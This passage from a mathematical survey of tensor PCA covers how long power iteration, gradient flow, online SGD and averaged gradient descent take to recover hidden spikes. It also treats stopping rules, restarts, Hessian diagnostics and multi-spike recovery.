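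The theorem has this form. When $\gamma$ is at most of order one but much larger than $(\log N)^{-(k-2)/2}$, the number of steps $T$ satisfies, up to factors close to one in the exponents,

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\big(C_k/\gamma\big)^{\frac{2}{k-2}}\Big)\;\le\; T\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\,\gamma^{-\frac{2}{k-2}}\Big)+\log_{k-1}\log_{k-1}N,$$

with $C_k=(k-2)^{k-2}/(k-1)^{k-1}$. The double logarithm is the time for the final growth, and $T$ is never much smaller than that either. The constant $C_k$ comes from asking how large a steady push would have to be to carry $X$ past the fixed point. For $k=3$ it is $1/4$, so as long as every $|Z|$ stays below $1/(4\gamma)$ there is no escape.

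| $\gamma$ ($k=3$) | $\lambda$ at $N=10{,}000$ | Lower bound on steps | Upper bound on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 4 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 270,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 23 | $5\times10^{21}$ |

These values come from asymptotic formulas and are rough at any real size. The bounds are far apart, and the upper bound is too high because several moderate pushes in a row are more likely than one large push. For $k=3$, a push of $0.7/\gamma$ followed by one of $0.5/\gamma$ is enough, which lowers the exponent in the waiting time by a quarter.

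As long as $\gamma$ is much larger than $(\log N)^{-(k-2)/2}$, the number of steps grows more slowly than any power of $N$. Power iteration therefore succeeds in polynomial time down to about

$$\lambda \sim \left(\frac{N}{\log N}\right)^{\frac{k-2}{2}},$$

slightly below the scale that Montanari and Richard conjectured. Wu and Zhou conjecture that the time becomes superpolynomial below this point, but their method cannot follow the iteration for that long.

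Averaging the tensor over its index orderings should help more than the logarithm does. Their tensor is not symmetrised, so their iteration is not exactly gradient ascent on the likelihood. This averaging divides the variance of the noise in each contraction by $k$, which is equivalent to replacing $\gamma$ with $\sqrt k\,\gamma$. If the recursion still holds for the symmetrised tensor, the upper bound for $\lambda=20$ falls from 270,000 steps to about 70.

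### The simulations and the stopping rule

For $k=3$, $N=200$ and $\gamma=1$, Wu and Zhou ran power iteration on 1,000 data sets and compared the values of $X$ in the first four steps with draws from the recursion. The histograms nearly coincide, although the theory would guarantee agreement for only a handful of steps at this size. At $\gamma=1$ the average overlap rises from near 0 towards 1 within ten steps, almost independently of $N$.

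They also measured how often the iteration reached an overlap above 0.99 for $N$ between 25 and 800, again with 1,000 runs per setting. The value of $\gamma$ needed for near-certain success falls as $N$ grows, consistent with the predicted logarithm. The range of sizes is too narrow to test the power of the logarithm, because the theory predicts a drop by a factor of only 1.4 over that range.

In practice the user knows neither $\lambda$ nor the overlap, and so needs another way to decide when to stop. Wu and Zhou wait until two successive iterates have a cosine of at least $1/2$ in absolute value, then take two more steps and stop. Before the escape, successive iterates are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of order $N^{-1/2}$, while two iterates that both contain much of the spike resemble each other. Under the conditions of the theorem on step counts, the output has an overlap close to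 1 with high probability, and the theorem's bounds also hold for the stopping time. In their simulations, cut-offs other than $1/2$ also worked.

The rule doesn't work for gradient descent with small steps, because successive iterates are almost identical from the start. It also needs care with a symmetrised tensor at small $N$, since spurious minima are then attracting fixed points of power iteration too, and the iterates would agree there just as they do at the spike. Checking the loss distinguishes a spurious minimum from the spike.

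### What restarts buy

The rescaled overlap $\sqrt N m$ of a random start is close to a standard Gaussian, so the best of $R$ independent starts has an overlap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log R}{N}}.$$

For $R=1{,}000$ the formula gives $3.7\,N^{-1/2}$, slightly above the exact average of $3.2\,N^{-1/2}$. Since the required signal scales like $m_0^{-(k-2)}$, a thousand starts lower it by a factor of 3 to 4 for $k=3$ and of 10 to 14 for $k=4$. The user cannot see which start is best, so they must run all of them to the end and keep the result with the lowest final loss.

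With $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=20$, a typical run of gradient flow should stall. The band of spurious minima ends at an overlap of 0.030. Among 1,000 pairs of starting points $x$ and $-x$, about three have a member beyond the band. For the best of these, the signal drift is three to four times the typical noise push, so at least one run has a fair chance of finding the spike.

Additional restarts bring quickly diminishing returns. For gradient flow to work at the polynomial-time scale $N^{(k-2)/4}$, a start would need an overlap of about $N^{-1/4}$, which takes roughly $e^{\sqrt N/2}$ attempts. At $N=10{,}000$, that is an overlap of 0.1 and about $e^{50}$ starts. At $N=400$, it is an overlap of 0.22 and about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, starts, which is few enough to run. A small experiment with many restarts can therefore appear to close a gap that restarts cannot feasibly close at larger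 $N$.

With $R=N^c$ starts, the required $\lambda$ falls by a factor of $(2c\log N)^{(k-2)/2}$. This is the same power of the logarithm as in Wu and Zhou's theorem, and for the same reason. Below the threshold, each step of power iteration lands on a practically new random point, so a long run is a series of restarts. Gradient flow needs a whole descent for each draw, while power iteration needs one contraction, so power iteration with the stopping rule is the better way to search for a lucky draw. Unfolding is better than either, since for $N=10{,}000$ it should work from $\lambda\approx4.9$ without needing one.

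### Slow or trapped?

A plateau in the loss does not by itself mean the run has failed, since successful runs in the matrix-tensor model also level off for a while. Three other measurements help, and none requires knowing the spike. The table gives their values for a pure order-3 tensor with $\lambda$ well above 2.

| | Still descending | Slow | Trapped | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H/N$ | above −1.63 and falling | near −1.63 | −1.66 to −1.63 | near $-\lambda$ |
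| Lowest curvatures | many negative | one isolated negative | none negative | all clearly positive |
| Ends of independent runs | – | – | nearly perpendicular | the same point |

The loss is the easiest to check. With noise alone, the minimum loss is about $-1.66N$ for $k=3$ and $-1.79N$ for $k=4$, so a final loss well below that must come from the spike. These values are limits for large $N$. Running the same code on pure-noise tensors of the same size as the data shows which final losses occur without a spike.

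The Hessian separates a slow run from a trapped one. With $u=-H/N$ and $P$ the projection that removes the direction of $x$, it is

$$\nabla^2H = -k(k-1)N^{-\frac{k-1}{2}}\,P\,Y[x^{\otimes(k-2)}]\,P+k u\,P.$$

For $k=3$, computing the Hessian takes one pass through the tensor, and a standard iterative routine then finds its lowest few eigenvalues. *Signal reconstruction in rough landscapes* (Cammarota, 2022) sorts stationary points by this spectrum. The case to look for is a bulk that touches zero with a single negative eigenvalue below it. The loss then still decreases along that eigenvalue's eigenvector, which may lead to the spike. Restarting the descent from a short distance either way along the eigenvector will show whether it does.

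In the matrix-tensor model this eigenvalue, $-\Lambda$, also determines how long a run needs, because the escape takes about $\log N/(2\Lambda)$ units of time. For $\Delta_3=1$, $1/\Delta_2=2.13$ and $N=10{,}000$, this is about 1,000 units. A user who stopped all runs at time 1,000 would count as failures most runs with $1/\Delta_2$ between the true threshold of 2 and about 2.13.

The slowdown begins even where no spurious minima remain. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also computed the convergence time from starting overlaps between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-42}$. Convergence took longer from smaller overlaps, but the same fit described all the cases up to a shift, so the estimated threshold did not depend on the starting overlap.

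The Hessian test is harder to read in small systems because the edge of the bulk fluctuates. In units where the bulk runs from $-2$ to $2$, these fluctuations are about $N^{-2/3}$, or 0.018 at $N=400$. At $1/\Delta_2=2.3$ the informative eigenvalue lies only 0.011 below the edge, so it can't be distinguished from the bulk when $N=400$. At $N=65{,}535$ the fluctuations shrink to 0.0006 and the eigenvalue should be clearly visible.

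For large $N$, agreement between independent runs suggests that they found the hidden vector. Trapped runs end in different minima, almost at right angles to each other, while successful runs end at the same point, up to sign for even $k$. At $N=100$, however, there are only a few spurious minima, so two trapped runs can end in the same one, and agreement is only weak evidence of success.

A stricter test works at any size if the noise level is known. Draw a fresh Gaussian noise tensor $G$ and form

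$$Y_1=\frac{Y+G}{\sqrt2},\qquad Y_2=\frac{Y-G}{\sqrt2}.$$

These two tensors have independent noise, and each contains the spike at strength $\lambda/\sqrt2$. One can run the algorithm on $Y_1$ alone and evaluate $\langle Y_2,\hat x^{\otimes k}\rangle$ at the unit vector $\hat x$ it returns. If $\hat x$ is a spurious minimum, the result is close to a standard Gaussian. If $\hat x$ is the spike, the result is about $\sqrt{N/2}\,\lambda$, which is 141 for $N=400$ and $\lambda=10$. The drawback is that the algorithm runs on a signal weaker by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

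### A Hessian that points to the signal only early on

A downhill direction that overlaps with the signal can be present in the Hessian early in a run and absent by the time the run reaches a plateau. Bonnaire and colleagues found this in phase retrieval with $\alpha N$ measurements of an $N$-dimensional signal. For their loss and large $N$, the Hessian at a random start has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the signal once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.13. The threshold states, where the descent ends, become unstable towards the signal only at $\alpha\approx6.55$, or 6.9 by a separate approximate calculation. Between these two values of $\alpha$, the informative direction exists at first but disappears during the descent. At $\alpha\approx5.05$, for example, it is gone after 3 units of time.

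For infinite $N$ the early direction doesn't help gradient descent, because it vanishes before the overlap can grow from $N^{-1/2}$, which takes a time of order $\log N$. At realistic sizes $\log N$ is small, and in many runs the overlap grows enough before the direction vanishes. One run with $N=2{,}048$ and $\alpha=3.1$ had reached an overlap of about 0.4 when its loss levelled off. A downhill direction still led from there to the signal, and the run recovered it completely, even though $\alpha$ was less than half the threshold for infinite $N$.

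In simulations with $N$ from 256 to 8,192, the success curves move to larger $\alpha$ in proportion to $\log N$. Bonnaire and colleagues plot full curves for three sizes, and these have no clear common crossing point. This makes it risky to estimate a threshold from such curves, since the usual method is to find where curves for different sizes cross. To remove this finite-size effect, they first held the runs at zero overlap until they reached the threshold states, then released them. The curves then met near $\alpha=5.5$, closer to 6.55 but still below it. Bonnaire and colleagues do not explain the remaining difference, but suspect further finite-size effects.

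According to Bonnaire and colleagues, the effect does not occur in the matrix-tensor model, because the strength $\theta$ of the signal's curvature relative to the noise is the same at every point of zero overlap. The informative direction is therefore present at all of these points or at none. For large $N$, the Hessian at one random point, computed before any descent, thus predicts whether gradient flow will succeed.

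In the pure tensor model, a window can also open and close because $\theta$ changes with the overlap. With $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$, $\lambda=60$ and a starting overlap of 0.01, $\theta$ is 1.47 and the Hessian has an isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly towards the spike. If the noise then pushes the overlap below 0.007, that eigenvalue merges with the bulk and the Hessian no longer has an eigenvector that points towards the spike.

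The lowest eigenvector is therefore worth computing at the start as well as at the plateau. If the early eigenvector is informative and the later one is not, the data contained enough information and the descent lost it. Bonnaire and colleagues started from the early eigenvector and recovered the signal completely once $\alpha$ reached about 2.14. *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models* (Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo, 2026) proves, for a broad class of problems that includes phase retrieval but not tensors, that an isolated eigenvalue of a suitable data matrix appears at a sharp threshold and that its eigenvector then overlaps with the signal. For the pure tensor, unfolding gives a better starting point, and Das and Schramm credit Montanari and Richard with proving that power iteration started there succeeds above the polynomial-time threshold.

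## Streamed samples and several hidden vectors

In some applications, many independent tensors arrive one at a time, and the algorithm uses each of them once. At order-one signal, it needs about $N^{k-2}$ samples, which is the gradient-flow scale expressed as a sample count. For small enough steps, it has been proved both that the algorithm succeeds with enough samples and that it fails with too few. In other applications, the tensor hides several vectors, and one also has to predict which of them the flow will find. For $k\ge3$, this depends on the starting point as well as on the signal strengths, so the flow often finds a vector with a weaker signal first.

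### One sample per step

*Online stochastic gradient descent* takes one step against the gradient of the newest sample's loss, rescales, and discards the sample. Let $x$ have length 1 in this part, and let $h$ be the step size:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{y}{\|y\|},\qquad y = x_t + h\,\nabla\langle Y^{t+1}, x_t^{\otimes k}\rangle.$$

Near the equator, the overlap then changes in one step by about

$$m_{t+1}-m_t \approx hk\sqrt N\,\lambda\, m_t^{k-1} \;-\; \tfrac12 h^2 kN\, m_t \;+\; h\sqrt k\; g_t .$$

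The term with $\lambda$ is the signal drift, and $g_t$ is a fresh standard Gaussian representing the sample's noise along $v$. The negative term comes from rescaling $x$ to length 1 after each step. A noise gradient has length about $\sqrt{kN}$ and is almost perpendicular to $x$, so every step makes the vector longer, and rescaling it shrinks its overlap with $v$. This has the same effect as the entropic pull in Langevin dynamics, with a larger step acting like a higher temperature.

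At a typical start, the drift exceeds the loss from rescaling only if $h$ is below about $2\lambda N^{-(k-1)/2}$. The drift alone would need about $N^{(k-3)/2}/(k(k-2)\lambda h)$ steps to escape. With $h$ near its upper limit, this comes to

$$M \sim \frac{N^{k-2}}{\lambda^2}$$

samples, up to a constant. Since $M$ samples are worth one tensor of strength $\sqrt M\lambda$, the condition is the familiar $N^{(k-2)/2}$. Smaller steps need more samples, in proportion to $1/h$, but the noise that accumulates along $v$ during the escape falls like $\sqrt h$.

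The table shows this trade-off for $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and a starting overlap of 0.01. The number of samples accounts for the loss from rescaling but not for the random pushes.

| Step $h$ | Drift divided by rescaling loss at the start | Samples to escape | Noise accumulated along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 10 | 17,600 | 0.005 |
| 0.00005 | 4 | 7,700 | 0.008 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 4,600 | 0.012 |
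| 0.0002 | 1 | no escape without a lucky push | – |

At $h=0.0001$ the accumulated noise is as large as the starting overlap, so the outcome depends partly on chance. The safer run with 17,600 samples has as much signal as a single tensor with $\lambda\approx133$. Most of the samples are needed to leave the equator. At $h=0.0001$, the overlap climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in only about 60 samples.

The 2020 paper by Ben Arous and colleagues proves that online descent succeeds above the threshold and fails below it. Here $M=\alpha N$, $h=\delta/N$, and each sample contains the spike without the factor $\sqrt N$. Online descent reaches strong recovery from a random start with positive overlap if $\alpha$ is much larger than $N^{k-2}(\log N)^2$ and $\delta$ lies well between $\alpha^{-1}$ and $\alpha^{-1/2}$. If $\alpha$ is much smaller than $N^{k-2}$ and $\delta$ is at most of order $\alpha^{-1/2}$,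 the overlap stays near zero throughout the run. When $\delta$ is of order one, their proof rules out success only up to $\alpha\sim N^{(k-2)/2}$.

The corresponding failure of gradient flow is still a conjecture. Online descent is easier to analyse because each sample's noise is independent of the current position, so the push along $v$ has its typical size at every step. There is also no fixed noise landscape, so there are no spurious minima to settle in. The exponent is the same, but here it comes from the balance between a weak drift and fresh noise.

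### The information exponent

The same analysis covers many problems besides tensors. Ben Arous and colleagues average the loss over the data and assume that this average, the *population loss*, is a function $\phi(m)$ of the overlap $m$ alone. The *information exponent* is the degree of the first non-zero term, after the constant, in the Taylor expansion of $\phi$ at $m=0$. Its coefficient must be negative so that the loss falls as the overlap grows. For tensor PCA, $\phi(m)$ is proportional to $-m^k$, so the information exponent is $k$, the order of the tensor.

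With exponent $k$, the number of samples $M=\alpha N$ has its threshold at

$$\alpha_c = 1 \;\;(k=1),\qquad \log N\;\;(k=2),\qquad N^{k-2}\;\;(k\ge3),$$

and the proof of success needs an extra factor of $\log N$ for $k=2$ and $(\log N)^2$ for $k\ge3$.

These figures assume that the function $\phi$ has a fixed size as $N$ grows, and that one sample's noise gradient has bounded variance along the hidden vector and total length of order $\sqrt N$. A tensor sample therefore has the form $v^{\otimes k}+W$, which corresponds to $\lambda=N^{-1/2}$ in the units used here. The threshold of $N^{k-1}$ samples at that strength is equivalent to the threshold of $N^{k-2}$ samples at $\lambda=1$, since both amount to a single tensor with $\lambda=N^{(k-2)/2}$.

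A small change to a problem can change its exponent. Suppose each data point pairs a Gaussian vector $a$ with a noisy value of $f(a\cdot v)$, and the algorithm fits $v$ by least squares. The exponent is 1 for $f(z)=z^3$, 2 for $f(z)=z^2$ (phase retrieval) and 3 for $f(z)=z^3-3z$, because subtracting $3z$ removes the part of $z^3$ that correlates with a linear function. By the theorem, the algorithm needs about $N^2$ samples for $z^3-3z$ and about $N$ for $z^3$, though the exponent hardly matters if the algorithm starts at overlap 0.5.

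If each sample is a matrix together with a tensor, the exponent is 2, the lower of the two orders.

### Two spikes and one estimator

Now let a single tensor contain several perpendicular unit vectors,

$$Y=\sqrt N\sum_{i=1}^r \lambda_i\, v_i^{\otimes k}+W,\qquad \lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_r,$$

and run the ordinary flow with one point $x$. Without noise, its overlaps $m_i$ satisfy

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=k\lambda_i m_i^{k-1}-k\,m_i\sum_a\lambda_a m_a^k .$$

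The sum is the same for every spike apart from the factor $m_i$, so it drops out of the ratio of two positive overlaps:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{m_1}{m_2}=k\left(\lambda_1m_1^{k-2}-\lambda_2m_2^{k-2}\right).$$

For $k\ge3$, the spike with the larger $\lambda_im_i^{k-2}$ at the start gains on the other, which increases its lead. For $k=3$, this is the spike with the larger $\lambda_im_i$. For a matrix ($k=2$), the right-hand side is $2(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)$, so the stronger spike gains on the weaker one from any start.

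Here is a case with $k=3$ and $N=10{,}000$ in which the weaker spike wins.

| | Stronger spike | Weaker spike |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $\lambda_i$ | 360 | 300 |
| Starting overlap $m_i$ | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Product $\lambda_im_i$ | 2.16 | 3.60 |
| Escape time if it were alone | 0.154 | 0.093 |

The weaker spike's overlap becomes large at about time 0.093, when the stronger spike's overlap is still only about 0.014. Once $m_2$ passes about 0.26, the sum in the equation outweighs the drift of $m_1$, and $m_1$ then falls quickly. The run ends at $v_2$ with a loss near $-300N$, although a point with a loss near $-360N$ exists. Noise can change which spike is found if both overlaps would become large at nearly the same time, but here noise of typical size would change each overlap by only about 0.0016 before the escape, which is too little to change the result.

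Huang and colleagues proved the same rule for power iteration, with absolute values: it converges to the spike with the largest $|\lambda_im_i^{k-2}|$, provided this quantity is at least $N^\varepsilon$ and leads the others by a fixed factor. For a random start they also give the probability of finding each spike. With two spikes, their integral simplifies to

$$\Pr(\text{weaker spike})=\frac2\pi\arctan\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\right)^{\frac1{k-2}}\right].$$

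For $k=3$, the chance of recovering the weaker spike is 44% when the other spike is 1.2 times as strong, 30% when it is twice as strong, and still 6% when it is 10 times as strong. In an experiment with $N=600$, spike strengths of 29.4 and 24.5, and 5,000 runs, the estimates form two clusters, one around each spike.

This makes a set of runs harder to interpret. Two successful runs can end at right angles to each other, as trapped runs do, but the losses of successful runs lie at a few distinct levels near $-\lambda_iN$. Repeated random starts find the spikes one by one, whereas for a matrix with unequal strengths every run finds the same spike.

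For odd $k$, only spikes with positive initial overlap compete under gradient flow. With two spikes, half of all starts have overlaps of opposite sign. For such a start $x$, the equation without noise predicts that the runs from $x$ and $-x$ find different spikes.

### Several estimators at once

*Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024) studies a method that updates $r$ estimators $x_1,\dots,x_r$ together and keeps them perpendicular to each other, to recover all $r$ spikes in a single run. The likelihood loss weights $x_j$ by $\lambda_j$, so the user has to know the relative strengths of the spikes, which is unnecessary when there is only one. Companion papers study Langevin dynamics and gradient flow on the same loss.

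There are now $r^2$ overlaps, with $m_{ij}$ the cosine between the spike $v_i$ and the estimator $x_j$. Leaving out the noise, Ben Arous and colleagues derive for gradient flow

$$\frac{dm_{ij}}{dt}=k\lambda_i\lambda_jm_{ij}^{k-1}-\frac k2\sum_{a,b}\lambda_a\,m_{aj}m_{ab}m_{ib}\left(\lambda_jm_{aj}^{k-2}+\lambda_bm_{ab}^{k-2}\right).$$

The sum keeps the estimators orthogonal. It is negligible near the equator, so each overlap grows independently there and would escape at a time proportional to $1/(\lambda_i\lambda_jm_{ij}^{k-2})$. The pair with the largest $\lambda_i\lambda_jm_{ij}^{k-2}$ therefore escapes first.

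As the leading overlap grows, it suppresses every other overlap in its row and column of the table of $m_{ij}$. An estimator close to one spike cannot stay close to another, and the remaining estimators cannot approach the same spike because they are perpendicular to the first. The suppression begins when the leading overlap reaches about $N^{-(k-2)/(2k)}$, or 0.22 for $k=3$ and $N=10{,}000$. The overlaps in other rows and columns lose at most about $\log N/N$, far less than their typical size of $N^{-1/2}$, and keep growing. Ben Arous and colleagues call this *sequential elimination*.

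One can predict the outcome by taking the largest entry in the table of $\lambda_i\lambda_jm_{ij}^{k-2}$, deleting its row and column, and repeating. For example, let $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$, $\lambda_1=1.2$ and $\lambda_2=1$, with many samples averaged.

| | Overlap with $x_1$ | Overlap with $x_2$ | $\lambda_i\lambda_jm_{ij}$ for $x_1$ | $\lambda_i\lambda_jm_{ij}$ for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0086 | 0.0048 |
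| $v_2$ | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.0144 | 0.0070 |

The largest product belongs to $v_2$ and $x_1$, so $x_1$ recovers the weaker spike. This eliminates the pairs with the second- and third-largest products. The remaining pair, $v_1$ and $x_2$, started with the smallest product and takes about three times as long to escape. The flow recovers both spikes but in swapped order, which is called *recovery up to a permutation*.

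For odd $k$, the procedure skips negative overlaps, so it may end before matching every spike. For even $k$, it matches every spike, up to sign.

### How many samples all the spikes need

The theorems for $k\ge3$ assume strengths of order one and give these sample sizes, apart from the problem of signs.

| Algorithm | First spike | All spikes | Condition on the strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online descent | more than $N^{k-2}\log N$ | more than $N^{k-2}\log N$ | none |
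| Gradient flow | $N^\alpha$ with $\alpha>k-2$ | more than $N^{k-1}$ | none |
| Langevin dynamics | $N^\alpha$ with $\alpha>k-2$ | order $N^{k-1}$ | each well above the next |

For $k=3$ and $N=10{,}000$, the two scales are ten thousand and a hundred million samples. The larger one is probably a limit of the proof, not of the algorithms. The single-spike proof's tight bound on the noise push holds only until the first spike emerges, after which only the worst-case bound remains. Online descent avoids this problem because it uses fresh samples. Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the gap for Langevin dynamics to their technique, and they have no lower bound ruling out success between the two scales.

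A simulation in the gradient-flow paper is consistent with this. With $k=3$, $N=1{,}000$ and only 1,000 samples, the flow recovered three spikes of strengths 3, 2 and 1 up to a permutation. With strengths 2, 1 and 0.1, it recovered only the first two. This fits the single-spike scale of $\sqrt N \approx 32$, since 1,000 samples raise a strength of 0.1 to an effective strength of only 3.2.

Langevin dynamics needs the condition on strengths because its thermal noise is as large as the starting overlaps and can change their order. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore prove *exact recovery*, in which $x_i$ finds $v_i$, with probability $1-1/\eta$ if the ratio of each strength to the next exceeds a constant times $(\eta\sqrt{\log\eta})^{k-2}$. Any guarantee of this kind requires a large ratio. Even without thermal noise, the arctangent formula for a single estimator and $k=3$ gives a 99% chance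 of finding the stronger spike only when the ratio reaches about 64.

### Why matrices are different

For $k=2$, strengths that differ by any fixed factor are enough for exact recovery, because the stronger spike's lead grows exponentially from any start. However, with $\lambda_2=\lambda_1/2$ and $N=10{,}000$, the mismatched overlaps $m_{12}$ and $m_{21}$ grow to the order of $N^{-1/4}=0.1$ by the time $m_{11}$ is large, and they begin to fall only when $m_{11}$ passes about 0.71.

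If the strengths are equal, the individual spikes cannot be recovered by any method. Let $u=(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w=(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$uu^\top+ww^\top=v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top,$$

so the data are identical for the two pairs and determine only the plane that both of them span. For $k=3$ the corresponding sums differ: contracting $v_1^{\otimes3}+v_2^{\otimes3}$ with three copies of $v_1$ gives 1, but with three copies of $u$ it gives 0.71. Equal strengths therefore do no harm for a tensor, and the starting overlaps decide which estimator finds which spike.

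In the matrix case, the estimators find the subspace spanned by the spikes. Let $A$ be the matrix of overlaps $m_{ij}$. The eigenvalues $\theta$ of $AA^\top$ measure how much of the spikes' subspace the estimators cover, and they all equal 1 when the two subspaces coincide. Without noise, each eigenvalue grows independently of the others at a rate proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$, going from about $1/N$ to 1 in a time of order $\log N$. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online descent recovers the subspace with somewhat more than $(\log N)^3$ samples. They leave open the case where the difference between spike strengths shrinks as $N$ grows.

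## Getting past the stall: averaging, annealing and better starting points

Gradient flow can escape the band of spurious minima only if $\lambda m^{k-2}$ is at least of order one, where $m$ is the starting point's overlap with the hidden vector. At the polynomial-time scale $\lambda\sim N^{(k-2)/4}$, this requires an overlap of at least about $N^{-1/4}$, but a random start has only about $N^{-1/2}$.

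Tensor unfolding supplies a better starting point, but averaging the gradient of the loss over the whole sphere is simpler and stays closer to gradient descent. For $k=3$, computing this average takes a single pass over a small part of the tensor. In October 2026, Das and Schramm proved that Langevin dynamics can compute the average by itself from a random start, and then use it to find the spike.

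### What averaging does to the noise

At a point $x$ with small overlap $m$, the downhill direction is the sum of a signal part, $k\lambda m^{k-1}\sqrt N\,v$, and a noise part. For odd $k$ the factor $m^{k-1}$ is never negative, so the signal part points towards $v$ even where the overlap is negative. The noise heights at two points $x$ and $y$ have correlation $(x\cdot y/N)^k$. At $N=10{,}000$, two random points have an overlap of about 0.01, so for $k=3$ this correlation is about one in a million. Averaging over many points therefore cancels most of the noise while preserving the signal.

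With $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=20$, the signal part of the gradient at a typical random point has length 0.6 and the noise part has length 173. Averaging over the whole sphere leaves the signal at 0.6 and reduces the noise to 1.7.

Some noise remains because all the gradients come from the same tensor. For $k=3$, the downhill direction at $x$ is $\frac3N\sum_{j,l}Y_{ijl}x_jx_l$, up to the projection onto the sphere, with $Y$ averaged over the orderings of its indices. The average of $x_jx_l$ over the sphere is 1 if $j=l$ and 0 otherwise. The average direction is therefore proportional to

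$$D_i=\sum_j Y_{ijj},$$

the *partial trace* of the tensor. The spike contributes $\sqrt N\lambda\,v_i\sum_jv_j^2=\sqrt N\lambda\,v_i$ to this sum. The noise contributes a Gaussian with variance about $N/3$ in each coordinate, and hence a random vector of length $N/\sqrt3$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$s=\frac{\sqrt3\,\lambda}{\sqrt N},$$

and the overlap of $D$ with the spike is about $s/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. At $\lambda=20$ this gives 0.33. Without averaging over the index orderings first, the factor $\sqrt3$ disappears and the overlap is 0.20.

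| $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$, $\lambda=20$ | Random start | Partial trace, raw tensor | Partial trace, symmetrised tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap $m$ | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| $\lambda m$ (the band ends at 0.60) | 0.2 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Signal drift (largest noise push about 2.45) | 0.006 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Escape time, signal only | 1.67 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

From the last of these starting points, the signal is stronger than the largest push the noise can exert near the equator. The point also has the correct sign, so no second run from the opposite point is needed. Computing this starting point uses at most $3N^2=3\times10^8$ of the tensor's $10^{12}$ entries, far less work than one step of gradient descent.

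For any odd $k$, Das and Schramm show that the averaged gradient has an overlap of order $\lambda N^{-(k-1)/4}$, as long as this is below one. Inserting it into the escape condition gives

$$\lambda m^{k-2}\sim\left(\frac{\lambda}{N^{(k-2)/4}}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The start is therefore good enough exactly when $\lambda$ reaches the polynomial-time scale.

### Even orders need the Hessian

For even $k$ the loss is the same at $x$ and $-x$, so the gradients at the two points are opposite and the average gradient over the sphere is zero. Both the signal and noise parts of the gradient average to zero in this way.

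The Hessian has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so its average survives. For $k=4$ it is, up to scaling and a multiple of the identity, the matrix with entries $\sum_l Y_{ijll}$. The spike adds $\sqrt N\lambda\,vv^\top$ to a symmetric Gaussian matrix, and the BBP transition decides whether an eigenvector reveals it. With symmetrised noise, each entry of the Gaussian matrix has variance about $N/12$, so the transition is at

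$$\lambda=\sqrt{N/12}\approx0.29\sqrt N.$$

This is the same constant as for unfolding a symmetrised order-4 tensor, although the matrix here is $N\times N$ instead of $N^2\times N^2$. At $N=10{,}000$ it gives $\lambda\approx29$.

Above the transition, the eigenvector already has an overlap of order one. Even orders are therefore easier than odd ones, where the averaged gradient at the same relative signal strength has an overlap of only $N^{-1/4}$ and descent must then raise it to order one. Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, point out this difference and note that earlier work had also needed more involved methods for odd orders but had not explained why.

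### Averaged Gradient Descent

Biroli and colleagues propose *Averaged Gradient Descent*, which continues past the first average, following the averaged gradient from the centre of the sphere to its surface. The state is a point $c$ inside the sphere, and $r=\|c\|/\sqrt N$ is its scaled distance from the centre.

1. Start at the centre, $c=0$.
2. Draw $R$ random points on the sphere whose mean is $c$ on average. Each is $c+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,u$, where $u$ is a random vector of length $\sqrt N$ perpendicular to $c$.
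3. Compute the gradient at each of these points and average the results.
4. Move $c$ a small step against the average, and return to step 2.
5. When $c$ reaches the sphere, all $R$ points coincide with it. From then on the method is ordinary gradient descent.

For even $k$, the first few steps instead follow the lowest eigenvector of the averaged Hessian, until the method settles on one of the two signs.

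The limit of infinitely many points is easy to compute for $k=3$. Up to a constant factor and terms that are small for large $N$, the point $c$ then follows

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=(1-r^2)\,D_i+\sum_{j,l}Y_{ijl}\,c_jc_l .$$

At the centre, only the partial trace has an effect. As $c$ moves outwards, the cloud of points shrinks and the ordinary gradient takes over. A simplified version moves straight along $D$ from the centre to the sphere and starts gradient descent there.

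A finite number of points gives part of the benefit. Averaging $R$ independent gradients reduces the noise by a factor $\sqrt R$, and inserting the resulting overlap into the escape condition gives a required signal of

$$\lambda\sim N^{\frac{k-2}{2}}\,R^{-\frac{k-2}{2(k-1)}}.$$

For $k=3$ this is $N^{1/2}R^{-1/4}$, so averaging over 16 points halves the required signal. The gain stops at $R\sim N^{(k-1)/2}$, where the fluctuating noise has fallen to the level of the noise that all the points share. In the example with $N=10{,}000$, this takes 10,000 points and reduces the noise from 173 to 1.7. Computing the partial trace directly gives the same result with a tiny fraction of the computation. Sampling is mainly useful for other losses, where no formula for the average is available.

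### The numerical evidence

Biroli and colleagues tested the infinite-$R$ version and its simplified form for $k=3$ and $N$ from 30 to 2,000, with 4,000 noise tensors at the smallest size and 60 at the largest. Both versions succeed above

$$\lambda\approx0.37\,N^{1/4}.$$

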